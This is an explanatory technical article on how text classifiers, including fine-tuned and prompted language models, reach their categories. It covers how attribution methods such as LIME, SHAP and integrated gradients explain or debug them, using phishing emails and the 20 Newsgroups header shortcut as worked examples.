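# Explaining and Debugging a Language Model's Document Classifications

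## How text classifiers reach a category and what an explanation of one says

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers filter spam, sort support tickets into "billing" and "technical", flag toxic comments, and identify a page's language. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe several ways to build one. People can write the rules by hand, but such rules break easily. For example, a rule that marks a review as positive when it contains "love" needs an exception for "don't love", and the exceptions accumulate. More often, a learning algorithm fits the classifier to documents that people have labelled. The newest option is to ask a large language model for the label. In the last two cases, there is no written rule to look up, so explaining an output means finding out which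 parts of the text the output depended on.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one after "so long and thanks for". The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but other words tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, "Trägheit" and "Energieinhalt", from the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, take three tokens each. This complicates explanations, because a method that scores tokens can return three scores for one word.

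Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers. BERT, an older language model still widely used for classification, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 768 numbers in each embedding. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and it processes text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted average of information from the other tokens, using weights calculated from the text itself. After a dozen layers, the numbers for "die" differ according to whether the sentence is about dice or death. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a plot of "die" in many sentences, in which its senses form separate clusters and the German article "die" forms another. So by the time the model reaches a category, the numbers for each token also depend on the other words in the text.

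The last step turns numbers into a category. The classifier computes one raw score per category, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(category k) = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all categories j

With two categories, the probabilities depend only on z, the first category's logit minus the second's. The probability p of the first category is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so z equals the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Textbooks often call this difference "the logit". A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.90. Because the curve flattens toward the ends, a change in z that moves the probability a lot near 0.50 hardly moves it near 0.99.

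### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest learned classifier is a linear model over word counts. It multiplies each word's count by that word's weight, then adds the results to a constant called the bias to get a sum, z. Word order doesn't affect z unless someone adds features for it.

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. For BERT, the software puts a special marker token in front of the document, runs everything through the layers, and uses the marker's final 768 numbers to represent the whole text. A small added component, the classifier head, multiplies these numbers by a table of weights (768 by 3 for three categories) to get the logits. Training on labelled documents sets the head's weights and usually adjusts the underlying model slightly. The head is often a linear model, so each logit can be broken down exactly into contributions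 from the 768 numbers, but each number mixes information from the entire document in a way nobody can interpret.

A prompted classifier needs no extra training for the task. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. In practice, people mostly let the model write out its answer. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that gives the model the role of an email security analyst, lists five criteria (including an urgent or manipulative tone and suspicious links), and limits the reply to one of two labels, "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email", with no explanation. Software that receives only this reply gets no score, although the model computed token probabilities to generate it. The five criteria show what the prompt's writers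 wanted the label to depend on, but the model may have based it on something else in the email.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared three fine-tuned models, BERT and two related ones, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The fine-tuned models matched or beat the prompted ones in accuracy, at much lower cost and with shorter delays. Stronger models to prompt have come out since, so the accuracy result may no longer hold, though the cost result seems more likely to. A company that wants explanations can also inspect every number inside a fine-tuned model it runs itself, whereas a vendor's interface may expose only the model's replies.

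### The linear case, where the explanation is exact

Take an invented linear classifier for the category "billing", with a weight of 0.8 for "overdue", 1.7 for "invoice", and a bias of −1.5. For the two-word message "overdue invoice":

z = (1 × 0.8) + (1 × 1.7) − 1.5 = 1.0

which gives a probability of 0.73. The explanation is the sum itself. "Overdue" contributed 0.8 and "invoice" contributed 1.7, and nothing is left over. Delete "overdue" and z falls by 0.8, whatever else is in the message. Write "invoice" twice and its contribution doubles to 3.4. The probabilities are less tidy: deleting "overdue" lowers the probability by 0.18 if "invoice" is there and by 0.15 if it isn't, because the curve from z to probability bends.

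Real systems often replace the raw count with a TF-IDF value, which is a count scaled down for words that appear in many documents, but the arithmetic stays the same. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) scores each word in a document by multiplying its TF-IDF value by its weight for the predicted category. A word supports the category if its score is positive and counts against it if the score is negative.

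An explanation can be exact without being sensible. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a linear sentiment classifier with six features and made-up weights, applied to a short film review. The review's three positive words add 7.5 and its two negative words subtract 10. With the other terms included, the total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. One of those terms is based on the logarithm of the review's length, and it adds 2.9 for this 66-word review. Without it, the probability would be about 0.11. The category therefore depends on the review's length, which few readers would have guessed but can see immediately from the sum.

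### Where the sum breaks down

A classification is harder to explain when the effect of one word depends on another, as in "don't love." A linear model can handle this if someone adds a feature for the pair, and the explanation then lists that feature. In a transformer, every token can affect the weight of every other token through attention, and there is no list of pairs to consult.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result. Apart from trivial cases (a constant output, or one that the first token fixes completely), a transformer's output can't be a sum of one weight per token, whatever the network's parameters and however many layers it has. If the output were such a sum, it would grow by the same amount each time a word was repeated, as in "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". But attention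 weights always add up to 1, so attention takes an average, and the average of identical things is the same however many there are. The output therefore stays the same when the word is repeated.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that mark where each token stands in the text, but real models have them. So Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, on artificial texts from a ten-word vocabulary in which the true log odds were the sum of the word weights. When the test texts repeated the word "perfect", the true log odds rose in a straight line with the number of repetitions, but the transformers' outputs stayed nearly constant. Simple fully connected networks learned the line without much difficulty.

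Nobody sends emails consisting of "perfect" nine times, so how much does this matter for real documents? Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single score with two per token: a value v, which is the token's effect on its own, and an importance s, which sets how much it counts next to the others. The log odds are then an average of the values, weighted by importance:

z = sum of aᵢ × v(tokenᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(s(tokenᵢ)) / sum of exp(s(tokenⱼ))

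In one film review, the explanation model gave "the" a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this model predicted the classifier's new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. But SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a single score, did as well on average as the best version of their model in a test of ranking the right words highest. Single scores are apparently good enough for ranking words, even when they are poor at predicting how much the output will change.

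In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives the email "Please verify your password by Friday" a phishing probability of 0.90.

| Words left in the email | Phishing probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| "verify" and "password" | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| "password" without "verify" | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| "verify" without "password" | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

No other word matters, alone or in combination. Deleting "Friday", or everything except the two words, changes none of these numbers.

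Removing either "verify" or "password" from the email lowers the score by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.80, far more than the 0.20 that the separate losses add up to. The losses don't add up in log odds either, where they are 0.81 for each word and 4.39 for the pair. This happens because either word alone is nearly enough for a high score. Removing "verify" therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if "password" is still in the email and by 0.70 if "password" is already gone. Both numbers are correct measures of what "verify" contributed, and a method that reports only one number for the word has to pick one of them or blend the two.

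### Attribution, and the difference between faithful and plausible

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a text contributed to a chosen model output. This output, called the target score, might be a category's probability, its logit, or the difference between two categories' scores. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for computing attributions, sorts the methods into those that change the input and measure the effect and those that use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Both kinds usually show the scores as colours on the text. For example, a BERT model trained to recognise emotions predicts "joy" for "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the strongest colour falls on "thrilled".

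Attributions for phishing emails can look stranger. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) lists word scores from LIME, a method that deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the results. One email opens with a demand for immediate action, and the classifier gives it a phishing score of 0.98. "Your", "account" and "password" count towards phishing, as expected, but "deletion" and "reset" count against it. The classifier may really treat "deletion" as a sign of a legitimate email, or LIME may have got the sign wrong, and the word scores alone can't show which.

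*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. It describes a hypothetical system that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, because those explanations accompany correct answers. Yet none of the explanations is faithful, since the coloured words and marks were chosen at random.

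Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with the correct labels, because an explanation should be true whether the prediction is right or wrong. This standard is demanding, and most people don't follow it when they are shown a highlighted email. They check whether the highlights match their own reasons. In the invented email, highlights on "by Friday" would easily pass that check, since deadlines are a well-known phishing trick, but they would be false because those words have no effect on the score.

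Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong about some inputs. Coloured text relies on what they call the linearity assumption, that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. This assumption does not hold for the invented email, where scores of 0.10 for "verify" and 0.10 for "password" correctly describe the effect of removing either word alone but are badly misleading about the effect of removing both.

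High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations are faithful. Kuikel (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, measured how closely the tokens that influenced a model's phishing label matched those that influenced its explanation of that label. The match was closer for the Llama models than for the Wizard model, even though the Llama models classified unreliably and the Wizard model did better.

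An attribution can look plausible without revealing a fault in the classifier, which is one reason why explaining a prediction and debugging a classifier are separate jobs. Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which someone examines an emotion classifier that keeps making mistakes. The highlighted words look reasonable, but the mistakes occur because the data came from several sources that numbered the emotions differently. Highlighting words in a single text would not have shown that.

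## Deciding whether to explain one prediction or debug the classifier

When an email lands in the junk folder, the recipient may want to know why. A developer who hears the same complaint from fifty people needs to know why the classifier keeps marking these emails as junk and whether it should. Both may start from the same highlighted email, but the recipient only needs an accurate explanation of one output, while the developer also has to consider emails that nobody has complained about yet.

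*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, similarly distinguishes between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

| | Explaining one prediction | Debugging the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did this document get this category? | Why does the classifier behave this way, and should it? |
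| Who usually asks | The recipient, or an analyst handling the document | The developer, often with a domain expert |
| Evidence needed | One document, its score, and the scores of edited copies | Many documents, the training data, and the effects of changing the data or the model |
| Success | A correct account of what this output depended on | Better results on the documents the fault affected, with no new faults elsewhere |

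A learned classifier can misbehave even when its code has no errors. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) define a bug as any defect in the data, the training or the input that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. A classifier can therefore have a bug before anyone has seen it make a mistake. Some researchers use "debugging" to mean finding the cause of an error, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also require fixing or reducing the problem.

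The same person can ask both kinds of question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an email program, built by Kulesza and colleagues in 2009, that let ordinary users right-click on an item and pick from a list of questions. "Why will this message be filed to folder A?" is about one message, while "Why does word x matter to folder B?" is about the classifier, because the answer applies to every message containing the word. The program could answer the second question from its weights because it used naive Bayes, a simple model with a separate weight for each word. A transformer doesn't have a separate weight for each word, and a word's effect in one email may not carry over to the next.

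People who get an explanation also need a way to object. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues in which people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback.

### The newsgroups classifier

A well-known example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. In a blog post, *LIME* (2016), LIME's developers describe training a random forest of 500 decision trees to separate the posts on atheism from those on Christianity. The two groups are supposedly hard to tell apart because they share so many words, but the forest classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly, which the developers found surprisingly high.

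They then explained one atheism post that the forest had classified correctly, with a probability of 0.57. LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP". All three come from one header line, "NNTP-Posting-Host", which holds the name of a computer. LIME's weights for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so removing those two words should change the probability of atheism to:

0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31

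The developers report that the actual probability is close to this. There are only two categories, so 0.31 for atheism means 0.69 for Christianity, and the forest would now misclassify the post. The 0.31 estimate is for a post that still contains the word "Posting".

This post went into the atheism category because of a header line, and that is enough to explain the prediction. Debugging means finding out why the forest learned the words in that line, how many other posts they affect, and what would happen on text with no headers, which requires looking at the data.

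The forest learned them because of a pattern in the training data. "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training examples, and only two of those examples are about Christianity, so almost any learning algorithm would pick it up. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note accompanying a change to the machine learning library scikit-learn, lists "nntp", "posting" and "host" among the most informative words for many classifiers on this dataset. The fault is therefore not limited to one forest or one explanation method.

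The header line probably goes with atheism because of how the posts travelled. The Christianity group had a moderator, and a contributor to Bartolich's *Moderator Vacancy Investigation* (2010) recalls that the same man had done the job for as long as anyone could remember. McKeon (1996) explains in *Moderated Newsgroups FAQ* that news servers e-mailed posts for such groups to the moderator, who posted the ones he or she approved. Posts that went through the moderator may have lacked the header line that other posts had. This is a guess, but it fits the counts.

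The people who prepared the dataset had already tried to keep classifiers from relying on headers that identify the newsgroup. According to a description on Hugging Face, the version sorted by date omits five such headers, including "Newsgroups" and "Path". They presumably left in NNTP-Posting-Host because it doesn't name the group.

Checking the test set next reveals the same flaw. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test posts, and again only two of those are about Christianity, so using the word raises the forest's score. But the word can't explain the whole score, because even if the forest gets all of those posts right, it must also get about 90% of the others right to reach 92.4% overall. Some of that may come from words related to the topics, and some from other words that merely happen to identify a group. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier trained without headers used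 the names of people who posted often. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a linear model trained on four of the groups has "keith" as its strongest word for atheism and "caltech" as its fifth. Both probably come from one frequent poster's email address, which other people quoted in their replies.

Testing a classifier on text from another source gives a better idea of how much misleading words harm it. In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, on the same two newsgroups and ran it on 819 web pages about each topic. They compared it with a version trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

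| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful on the web pages. Anyone choosing between the two by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse there. Headers and names don't account for all of the drop, though, since the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways too.

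What to change depends on what the classifier is for. If it only had to sort posts from these two groups in 1993, the header would be a good clue. It is a poor one for anything else, and the Usenet standard, Murchison (2009), *Netnews Article Format*, lists it as obsolete. The obvious repair is to strip the headers and retrain. The scikit-learn library has an option that tries to remove headers, signatures and quoted text, and its documentation describes the scores of the model trained with them as "over-optimistic". Test accuracy will probably fall after retraining, but that does not mean the repair failed.

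### Four cases and what each calls for

Two separate checks determine whether to explain a prediction, debug the classifier or do neither. The first is whether the predicted category is right. Someone has to read the document to settle this, since its label may be wrong. The second is whether the prediction depended on things that would also indicate the category in other documents.

**Right category, good reasons.** Suppose the email "Please verify your password by Friday" is phishing. The classifier gives it a phishing score of 0.90, and the score depends on "verify" and "password", which an analyst might also point to. The analyst can accept the result. The developer has learned less, because a reason that works for one email may fail on others. A genuine notice from an IT department could contain the same two words and get the same score. The developer would learn more about the classifier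 by testing it on some genuine notices than by explaining another phishing email.

The classifier put the atheism post in the right category for bad reasons. A developer who investigates only complaints and errors will miss this problem because the answer is correct. The classifier needs debugging, starting with a check of how many other documents the same words affect. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the category to be predicted. A model could score well by using the ID numbers and then fail on new patients.

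They also tested whether people notice this kind of fault. They deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing explanations of the same ten predictions. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

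Those students had a fairly easy task, because the snow was clearly visible and both mistakes pointed to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test, also on images, with 200 participants. Only some participants knew in advance which shortcuts to look for. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the uninformed group detect a model that relied on a shortcut. One kind helped the informed group, but only when the shortcut was visible. In separate measurements, attributions sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

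Shortcuts may sometimes be easier to spot in text, since anyone can see that "NNTP" has nothing to do with religion. But a shortcut can also be an ordinary word. If most of the complaints in a company's training data happen to be about one printer, the printer's name will look like a sensible reason to file an email under "complaint". Highlighting the name would help only a developer who already suspected it.

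A classifier can choose the wrong category for an understandable reason. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, with probabilities of 0.32 for electric and 0.24 for acoustic. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both. They think this should increase trust in the classifier, because it was not behaving unreasonably.

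That seems right for a single mistake, but understandable mistakes can still be frequent. If the invented phishing classifier gives a genuine password notice 0.90, the recipient needs the email back and perhaps an explanation, while the developer needs to know how often this happens. An occasional error may be acceptable in order to catch real phishing, but a bank that sends thousands of genuine notices can't accept losing them. In that case, since no stray header is causing the errors, the developer would look for ways to separate the two kinds of email, such as adding more genuine notices to the training data or using information about the sender.

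Sometimes the classifier is correct and the label is wrong. For example, an annotator in a hurry marks a phishing email as safe, the classifier calls it phishing, and the accuracy calculation counts an error. Changing the classifier to agree with the label would make it worse. The label needs correcting, and if the annotator misunderstood the instructions, similar labels do too. The developer should check both the test set, where wrong labels distort the measured accuracy, and the training set, where they can teach the classifier bad associations.

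Attributions may not help much with finding mislabeled training examples. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped 10% of the training labels for a network that told birds from dogs. They then compared attributions for the same picture from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with the wrong label. For every method they tried, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. In their study with 54 participants, people rejected the models trained with wrong labels, but they relied mostly on the predictions rather than the attributions.

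These were image models, and word scores could behave differently. A more direct approach is to find the training examples that influenced a prediction and check their labels. In work on spam classification covered in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, Koh and Liang used a method that estimates how a prediction would change without a given training example. They tested it by flipping 10% of the labels at random and using the method to choose which labels to check.

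An error report doesn't distinguish a phishing email mislabelled as safe from a genuine password notice that the classifier mistook for phishing. Both appear as emails classified as phishing but labelled safe, so someone has to read them before deciding whether to change the label or the classifier.

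## Choosing the score, the text units and the baseline

Before an attribution method can run, someone has to choose which number to explain, which pieces of text to score, and what it means for a piece to be absent. Software supplies defaults for all three, so people often make these choices without noticing. Different choices can give the highest score to a different word for the same email and classifier, and each result may be correct for the question those choices define.

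### The target score

Suppose a linear classifier sorts support messages into "billing", "complaint" and "technical", and someone writes "Refund this unacceptable invoice". The first three columns of numbers show each word's contribution to each logit. "This" contributes nothing, and the classifier has no bias terms.

| Word | Billing | Complaint | Technical | Billing minus complaint | Billing minus technical | Fall in billing probability if deleted |
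|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| invoice | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| unacceptable | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.17 |

The logits add up to 3.8, 3.2 and 1.1, so the probabilities are 0.62 for billing, 0.34 for complaint and 0.04 for technical. "Refund" contributes most to the billing logit, but it adds almost as much to the complaint logit, so it hardly affects the gap between them. "Invoice" contributes most to billing's lead over complaint, while "refund" contributes most to its lead over technical. "Unacceptable" adds 0.2 to the billing logit, yet deleting it raises the billing probability because it adds much more to the complaint logit.

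The probability column looks like the contrast with complaint for a reason. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, set out the formula for methods based on gradients, the derivatives of the score. Explaining the probability of category t gives each feature a score proportional to:

(score for logit t) − sum of αₛ × (score for logit s) over the other categories, where αₛ = exp(logit s) / sum of exp(logit k) over the categories other than t

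In the example, α is 0.89 for complaint and 0.11 for technical, so an explanation of the billing probability mostly compares billing with complaint. Eriksson and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on nine image classifiers and found that small pixel changes guided by this weighted contrast raised the category's probability and the accuracy, while changes guided by the logit alone mainly raised the logit.

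The library that Poché and colleagues built explains logits by default, because softmax makes each category's probability depend on the other categories' logits. Logits suit someone who wants to know what the model treats as evidence for a category such as billing. They are much less suitable for explaining why the model chose billing over other categories, since the billing logit can rise along with the others, a problem that the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also raises. Probabilities barely change near 0 or 1, so confident predictions get tiny attribution scores. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the second category.

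The choice of alternative class can determine whether a fault shows up. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to sort short biographies into 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns and measured the change in the predicted profession's share against one alternative, p(predicted) / (p(predicted) + p(alternative)). For biographies that the model labelled "paralegal", the share fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points against attorney, 1.2 against accountant and 0.02 against composer. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women. A developer who compared paralegal only with composer would have concluded that names and pronouns didn't matter.

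When the classifier has made a mistake, the obvious category to compare with its prediction is the correct one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this for errors in generated text, explaining the wrong token's logit minus the right token's. They could find a clean pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Finding a pair is easy for a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Even with clean pairs, the study's scores were informative for only some failures.

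A prompted classifier that must answer "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email" allows the same comparison at the first token where the labels differ. If the vendor's interface returns only text, the score has to come from asking repeatedly and counting the answers. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool for building attributions, requests ten replies for each edited text and uses the proportion that meet a condition, such as containing "no". If deleting a word lowers the true phishing probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the difference between two samples of ten has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than the drop itself. A hundred replies to each version would reduce the standard error to 0.05.

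### The text units

Fine-tuned models read word pieces, but people want scores for words, so an explanation has to combine the scores of each word's pieces. Suppose a word has three pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, and the next word is a single token with a score of 0.5. Adding gives the split word 0.6, which ranks it first. Averaging gives it 0.2 and taking the largest score gives it 0.4, so both rank it second. Adding makes most sense for methods that divide a total among the tokens, because the word scores still add up to that total. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, divides the change in a response's log-probability when it masks the context. Averaging puts rare words at a disadvantage because tokenizers tend to split them.

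Methods that remove text can take out all the pieces of a word together, or a whole sentence. The effect can differ from the sum of the effects of smaller removals, as with "verify" and "password" in the invented email. Scoring only individual words badly underestimates their combined effect in this email, while scoring only sentences doesn't show which words mattered.

Emails also have parts, and the parts matter because they lead to different repairs.

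| Part | What it may bring into the classification |
|---|---|
| Header | Addresses and routing lines that identify a sender or a mail system |
| Subject | A few words, often repeated in the body |
| Body | The new message |
| Quoted reply | Somebody else's words, perhaps about an older problem |
| Signature | Names, job titles, phone numbers |
| Footer | Legal notices and unsubscribe links that are the same on thousands of emails |

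Suppose a customer writes "That's fixed, thanks, but now I can't log in" above a long quoted exchange about an invoice, and the classifier labels the email as billing. Word scores would highlight "invoice" and look sensible. Scores by part would show that the quoted exchange outweighed the new message, and the developer might try removing quoted text before classification. This requires scoring a word separately when it appears in both the new message and the quoted exchange. The parts must also come from the text the classifier received, after any software has stripped headers or converted the formatting.

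Long threads create another problem, because many classifiers read only a limited number of tokens. If a classifier reads the first 500 tokens of a 700-token email, the last 200 have no effect, and a correct attribution gives them zero. A reader may wrongly conclude that the link at the bottom was part of the input and didn't affect the score. Deleting a 40-token greeting also brings 40 previously unread tokens into the input, so the greeting's score includes their effect. Replacing each removed token with a mask token avoids this by keeping the length the same. An explanation of a truncated email should mark the cutoff.

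CafGa lets users define the text units themselves. In one example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against sending a customer who won't eat raw meat to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Sentence scores identified two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. Scoring phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately showed that it had, and raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. That score depends on how fast the prediction changes as the tool removes or adds the top-ranked units.

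In a small user study, ten people, four of them without machine learning experience, built explanations with the tool. Four experts compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The novices rated the tool's ease of use 3.0 out of 7 and the other participants rated it 5.0, but both groups found the tool helpful for understanding the model.

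The 64% is a rough figure because there were only four judges. They also chose the explanation they found most helpful, which is closer to judging plausibility than faithfulness. Someone who sees the scores can keep redrawing the units until the highlights match their own reasons. The fidelity score offers some protection, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that this check is circular, since it and the scores it tests both come from removing text. Choosing the units before looking at any scores is an easy precaution.

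Smaller units also take more computation. MExGen saves time by scoring large blocks first and splitting only the highest-scoring one, but it can miss an important phrase in a block that scored low. For example, a paragraph could score close to zero if one phrase pushes the model toward "phishing" and another pushes it equally toward "safe".

### The baseline

To find out how much "password" contributed, a method has to compare the email with a version without that word. Deletion gives "Please verify your by Friday", which is ungrammatical. Masking puts a special marker token in the gap. Replacement with a likely word might give "Please verify your account by Friday", which reads well, but a real classifier may treat "account" as a sign of phishing too. The score then measures only how much more strongly "password" suggests phishing than "account" does. Gradient-based methods also need a baseline,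 usually a set of numbers that represents the absence of text.

Unnatural text is a problem because the classifier never learned what to do with it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone. The model had no training label for that input, so its output depends largely on things like the random starting weights, which therefore affect every score.

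Jacovi and colleagues are less concerned about masks because models like RoBERTa were pretrained on masked text. But that pretraining was for predicting the missing word, not for classifying incomplete text, so Hase and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. They propose including heavily masked copies of the documents, with the usual labels, when fine-tuning. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. For a classifier already in use, the method helps only if the owner is willing to retrain it and explain the new one.

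Removing text can also bias a classifier toward one category, a problem called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image were covered and the tumor was left visible. If gaps of any kind push a phishing classifier toward "safe", every word will look like evidence of phishing, because removing any word leaves a gap. A developer can check for this bias by masking random words in a few hundred emails and seeing whether the proportion classified into each category changes.

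Prompted models often have no mask token, so people have to choose another replacement for the words they remove. Sridhar and colleagues used the string "UNKWORDS" for Llama, but a model might well classify an email as suspicious because it asks someone to "verify your UNKWORDS". The choice of replacement can greatly change the measured effect. In *OmniTrace* (2026), replacing a random passage with blank tokens cut the average probability of each output token by about 3%, while filling it with one averaged embedding cut it by over 80%, whatever the passage contained.

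Likely replacements keep the text natural, and *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses many of them at once. BERT proposes words for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over them:

p(category without word i) = sum of p(category | text with w in the gap) × p(w | rest of the text), over candidate words w

This method can understate a word's importance because the original word is among the candidates. Suppose BERT gives "password" a 60% chance of filling the gap in the invented email, and no other candidate affects the classifier. The average is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.86, so the score for "password" drops from 0.10 to 0.04. At 98%, the score would be 0.002. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect for the phrase "stepping stone" in a film review, where BERT gave each word about a 98% chance given the other.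 Both words scored near zero, even after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the scores evidently reflected BERT's predictions rather than the classifier's behaviour.

They found no evidence that averaging over replacements beats deleting one word. Deleting a single word seldom affects a classifier much anyway. LIME, however, removes about half the words at a time, and replacing them using BERT improved its scores on several tests, though not its agreement with the words that people had highlighted.

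It is best to choose the text unit and the baseline together. Deletion works well for whole parts of an email, such as a signature or footer, because what remains is still an ordinary email. For single words, every baseline introduces some distortion, so if the highest-scoring word changes between deletion and masking, the explanation should include both results.

### Stating the question for a prompted classifier

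A fine-tuned classifier has a fairly clear input and output, but a prompted model reads its instructions, some formatting tokens, the email and every token it has already written. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things, including what is held fixed.

| Element | Fine-tuned phishing classifier | Prompted model that reasons before its label |
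|---|---|---|
| Score | Log odds of phishing | Logit of the "phishing" label minus that of "safe" |
| What is held fixed | Nothing | The instructions, and perhaps the reasoning |
| Output explained | The category | The label, one step of reasoning, or the whole reply |
| Generation process | One pass from text to category | One token at a time, each depending on the earlier ones |
| Eligible features | Words of the email | Words of the email, and perhaps of the reasoning |

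Text that the analyst holds fixed stays in the model's input unchanged but receives no score. Nguyen tested how much such choices matter on 120 short factual questions, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. When every token could receive a score, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. Holding the generated tokens fixed removed their share and also changed which prompt tokens ranked highest. About half of the top five changed.

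Switching between the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. These figures come from one method and mainly one model, answering questions in at most 16 tokens, so there is no reason to expect 29% in email classification. The mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy probably does carry over. It consists of seeing high scores on the model's own words and concluding that the prompt didn't matter.

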